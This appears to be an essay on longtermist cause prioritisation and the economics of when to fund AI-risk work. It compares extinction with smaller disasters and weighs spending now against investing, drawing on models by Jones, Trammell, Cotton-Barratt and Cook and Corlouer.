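The figure of 10²⁴ future lives is a bigger problem. For their estimates, Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of people that Earth, the solar system or the galaxy could support by how long humanity might live there. For Earth alone, 10 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries gives only 10¹⁴. The larger numbers come from people or digital minds filling space. Resources limit a population that fills whatever space it reaches, so saving a life with a bed net would not make that population permanently larger.

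If the gain from bed nets lasts only in the Earth-bound future, spending $100 on them adds about 28 future lives. Spending $100 on biosecurity still adds 200 million, because preventing extinction also protects the large futures. Biosecurity therefore ranks above bed nets instead of below them.

A defender of the calculation could reply, as Bentham's Bulldog does to Thorstad, that we can't be certain. If there is a 1% chance that today's gain in population carries through to the vast futures, bed nets add 2.75 billion expected lives and again come out ahead. They fall behind only if that chance is below about 1 in 1,400. It is hard to see what evidence could show whether the chance is that small, so the calculation can't settle which option is better.

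### Can a donor prevent only one size of disaster?

A critic objected in 2026 that the paper's model gives each disaster its own budget, while a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. If nobody can say how much of the money goes to each size of disaster, the condition that the last dollar spent does equal good everywhere no longer applies to each disaster separately. A donor can't choose to prevent only the pandemic that kills 35% of people, where the ratio peaks in the Barro-Becker calibration.

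A donation can save lives from disasters of different sizes, so its ratio is an average of the ratios for each size, weighted by how many current lives the money saves from each. Suppose smaller pandemics have a ratio of 0.8 and extinction has a ratio of 1. A general health programme that gets 90% of its benefit from smaller pandemics has an average ratio of 0.82. A programme aimed at extinction might still get half its benefit from smaller pandemics, which would give it an average of 0.9. The two programmes would then differ by 0.08, less than half the difference of 0.2 between smaller pandemics and extinction.

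The objection makes it harder to prove that any cause should come first, including extinction, so it doesn't restore the case for putting extinction first. It matters least for disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion, since a mixture of ratios that all equal 1 is still 1.

Some projects target extinction more narrowly than others. A refuge that could keep a few thousand people alive would do almost nothing in an ordinary pandemic but might prevent extinction in the worst one. Better hospitals would probably save many lives in an ordinary pandemic but do little to prevent extinction in the worst one. To rank real projects, a donor would need to estimate how much each one reduces the risk at every level of severity, and how far the population would recover from a catastrophe at each level.

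## Whether to fund AI-risk work now or invest and spend later

AI could cause disasters of many sizes, so a funder of work on AI risk must decide which ones to try to prevent, and whether to pay for work this year or invest the money and pay for more work later. Alexandrie and Eden's result bears on which disasters to try to prevent. The donor in their model cannot wait, so deciding when to spend requires other models.

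### Extinction or a disaster with survivors

Suppose AI-controlled weapons might start a war that kills 10% of people and destroys 10% of capital and natural resources. In Alexandrie and Eden's framework, this war has a long-term value ratio of 1, the same as extinction. Lowering the chance of the war by one in a million is then worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten million. A funder therefore has to compare the costs of the two reductions, even though the war would leave survivors.

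A pandemic designed with the help of AI is harder to rank. It would leave factories and farmland intact, so its ratio could be above or below 1. The ratio is little help if an AI takes control and leaves people alive but powerless, because much of that loss doesn't depend on the number of people. If machine labour makes natural resources the limit on population again, extinction is again especially bad compared with a smaller disaster, unless that disaster also stops the survivors from rebuilding their technology.

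The ratio also assumes that policymakers already spend in the best way for people alive today. For AI, there is reason to doubt this. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, modelled a society that cares only about its living members and faces a one-off risk of extinction from AI in about ten years. Its best level of spending satisfies

spending on AI risk / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

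Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, or 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%.

Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. If money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This rises to 29.5% if the model also gives weight to as many future people as are alive today. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs but zero in a third, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

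The calculation uses a standard value for a life, but nobody has measured how much a dollar reduces AI risk, so the exact percentages mean little. However, 1% of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and no government spends close to that on AI risk. If Jones is roughly right, governments spend too little on AI risk even counting only the benefits to their living citizens. An extra dollar might then do more good on AI than the ratio alone would suggest.

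Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer one explanation for the neglect. In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying individually, everyone has a yearly chance M of dying together, and b is the birth rate. Someone who cares about the whole family line multiplies next year's welfare by

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace individual deaths, the last two terms cancel and leave 1 − M. Having children makes up for one's own death but not for extinction. Someone who raises their estimate of M from zero to 1% a year will therefore value a benefit fifty years away about 40% less. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

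In Jones's model, by contrast, doubling the risk from 0.5% to 1% nearly doubles the best level of spending, from 8.3% to 15.8% of GDP. The results differ because spending lowers the risk in Jones's model, while Growiec and Prettner calculate impatience with M held fixed. They allow an exception for people who believe a particular measure will work. But this exception covers most of the people who would pay for such a measure, so the paradox seems too narrow to explain much of the neglect on its own.

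### Comparing two dates

A higher yearly risk also makes it more dangerous to leave money in the bank. To see how much this matters, compare spending a dollar now with investing it for T years. This is an illustration and not a result from any of the papers. Waiting wins if

(1 + r)^T × s × k > 1

Here r is the yearly return on the investment, s is the chance that the risk is still open and the money still usable after T years, and k is how much a dollar will then reduce the risk, relative to a dollar now. With a return of 5%, a wait of ten years and s = 0.6, the investment growth multiplied by s is 0.98. Waiting is then better only if k is above about 1.02, so a donor who expects later work to be even slightly more effective should wait. If s is 0.4, k has to be above about 1.53.

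One reason k might be high is that donors learn. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP is the rate of pure time preference), Trammell (2018) wrote that if donors didn't learn, whether to give now or later would depend roughly on whether money grows faster than the cost of doing good. But he thought learning should outweigh everything else, because donors had no good way to forecast the long-run effects of what they funded.

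The value of k also depends on how much money everyone spends at each date. Each extra dollar spent at a given date achieves less than the one before, partly because a limited number of people can do the work. In one model of AI-safety funding, described below, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more progress that year, while spreading the same budget over two years produces about 62% more progress than spending it all in one. So a large funder should usually spread its spending so that the last dollar does equal good at each date, after accounting for the return on savings and the chance that later spending comes too late.

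### The case for waiting

80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* describes people who think our main task today is to prepare for a more important time later on. Trammell's model gives patient longtermists an economic argument. In the model, funders who discount the future at different rates each have a fixed budget to spend on something they all value. In the simplest versions, the impatient funders pay for everything early on, and the patient funders invest all their money and pay for everything later.

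In a simplified example, an impatient funder has $100 million, earns 5% a year and spends the $5 million interest each year. A patient funder has $1 million and also earns 5%, but discounts the future by only 0.5% a year, to allow for the chance that something ruins the plan. A dollar the patient funder spends today would add to $5 million of other spending. If invested for fifty years, that dollar would grow to about twelve dollars, and other spending would still be $5 million a year. If the good done rises with the logarithm of total spending, the patient funder should spend nothing for about 136 years, when the fund will hold about $900 million.

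If the impatient funders in Trammell's model know that someone else will pay for the later years, they can take advantage of that by spending their own money even sooner. The patient funder can still gain a great deal by waiting, and typically gains most, relative to the size of the fund, when that fund is a tiny part of the total.

This reasoning doesn't rely on data that could go out of date, but it does rely on two conditions that AI risk may not meet. The work has to stay useful for a very long time (more than a century in the example), and the other funders have to be spending too fast by the patient funder's standards. If they are spending too slowly, the same reasoning implies that the patient funder should spend now.

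### The case for spending early

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work that would help if it came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in 20 to 70 years. He also assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that case, going from 10 to 20 researchers raises the chance of success about as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra researcher matters less the more work others will do.

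If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on the problem, so one person's contribution today is a small part of the total. If it comes early, only people working now can help. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and used the medians. They thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total:

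0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

Work aimed at early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though early AI was much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that 1% more today means 1% more at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median estimate was three times as much on late AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

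The 0.22 is now badly out of date. It implies about an 18% chance that AI would arrive by 2035, assuming it arrives by 2085. The second model favours early AI once that chance exceeds 25%. At 50%, with the other inputs unchanged, the first model would favour early AI by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. The other inputs have surely changed too, since far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

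Donors who spend early can pay to train researchers instead of funding research directly. Training is also a form of investment, though in people rather than shares. Cotton-Barratt cites Toby Ord's argument that growing the field should come first and most direct work later.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built the most detailed model of the question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A single funder controls all the money for AGI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. The funder tries to maximize

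U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate, d, is 2% a year and covers other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Q depends on the research and influence built up so far and follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last efforts achieve little, while those in between achieve a lot. Half of any influence fades in under three years, and influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it.

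The best share of the fund to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030, was roughly as follows:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3%. The S-shaped curve explains why the hard case has both the highest and the lowest rates. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades to go can save until it has enough money to get there. The best schedule does 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if AGI is of medium difficulty and expected around 2030, but less than 2% better if it is hard and expected around 2050.

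These results depend on about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The inputs for money went out of date within weeks. The model's estimate of the money held by donors in the effective altruism movement was $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Its estimate of how fast the movement's money was growing was about 20% a year. Without his fortune, the growth since 2015 comes to about 6%.

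A smaller fund and slower growth both lower the best spending rate in the model. But when Cook and Corlouer assumed growth of only 5%, the best rate was still higher than the rate at which donors were spending. Their conclusion that donors should speed up therefore probably still holds after the loss of FTX, although the exact percentages don't. They cited an October 2022 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which had a median of 2040 for AGI and a one-in-four chance that it would come after 2072. For anyone who now expects AGI sooner, the columns further to the left in the table are more relevant.

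The model leaves out some things that could change the answer. It barely accounts for safety research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. The funder in the model also can't delay AGI by spending money.

### Is this the most important time?

The philosophical dispute behind these models is whether we live at what Parfit called the "hinge of history", a time when our choices matter more than they ever will again. If a more important time is coming, k will be high then, and patient donors should save for it.

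In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that we probably don't live at the most influential time in history. *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes his two main arguments. The first is that if the future is very large, almost everyone who ever lives will live after us. With 10²⁴ future lives, the people alive today are fewer than one in a hundred trillion, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we were the most influential. The second is that people's ability to shape the future has grown with their wealth and knowledge, and there is no obvious reason for that growth to stop now.

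Olle Häggström replied in a chapter on patient and urgent longtermism, in the same collection by Greaves and colleagues as Alexandrie and Eden's. According to the essay, he accepts that the starting probability may be tiny but thinks the evidence can overcome it, because we know we live close to very unusual events, such as the first journeys into space and the development of advanced AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most important century is the one in which people first build advanced AI. If we know we are living in that century, the chance that ours is the most important is 10%, however many centuries follow. Häggström also doubts that anyone understands this kind of reasoning well enough to rely on it.

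The philosopher Andreas Mogensen found a problem in how MacAskill defines the question. MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. But if we knew that so many people were still to come, we would know that humanity won't die out soon, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. If the number is only an expected value, humanity might end this century, and our being among the most influential people would no longer be so surprising.

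The essay adds its own argument for acting early. If we save our money and this is the crucial time, we may lose everything, whereas if we spend it and the crucial time comes later, later generations will have plenty of time to save again. This works well if the crucial time is a thousand years away. But the essay acknowledges that it works badly if the crucial time is twenty years away, because we would have spent the money just before we needed it most.

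The dispute matters less for AI funding than it may seem, because someone who thinks the next thirty years are the most important in history could still invest for ten of them before spending. In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) assessed six existing definitions of the term, partly on whether they help people make decisions, and found that none fully met their criteria. A donor does better to estimate s and k directly.

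### The choice in late 2026

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is a little over a thousandth of 1% of one year's US GDP. We can't tell from this figure whether donors have been spending faster since 2022, because that depends on how much they still hold.

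How much they hold depends partly on the value of AI companies. Some of Anthropic's early investors also fund AI safety, and a stock market listing makes it easier for them to sell shares and give the money away. If many do so over the next few years, other donors have a reason to spend sooner, because donors who save would later have to compete with the new money to fund the same projects, which lowers k.

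For donors who keep their shares, r may be high, but it is likely to be highest when s is lowest. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances quickly, the shares triple, and the chance that the money can still help is only 20%. In the other, AI advances slowly, the shares lose a fifth of their value, and the chance is 90%. If k is 1, waiting is worse than spending now, because multiplying growth by chance in each future and then averaging the results gives 0.66. Multiplying the average growth by the average chance instead gives 1.05, which wrongly makes waiting look better. Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) allows for this kind of problem by letting the interest rate, the discount rate and the cost of the work vary together over time.

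Forecasts of when AI will match the best human experts still differ by a decade or more, and this affects s, the probability that the chance to reduce the risk still exists, more than anything else does. Suppose that this chance ends when such AI arrives, and that the probability of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. For someone with a median forecast of 2030, s after ten years is about 0.18. At a 5% return, waiting is worthwhile only if a dollar spent in ten years does about 3.5 times as much good as a dollar spent now. For someone with a median of 2040, s is about 0.61, and the later dollar needs to do only about 1% more good.

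Shorter waits are easier to justify. Even with a median of 2030, a two-year wait requires a k of only about 1.28. AI that helps with safety research could plausibly make a research dollar that much more effective within two years. It is less likely to do the same for money spent on influencing AI developers, since Cook and Corlouer expect influence to get more expensive as the field grows.
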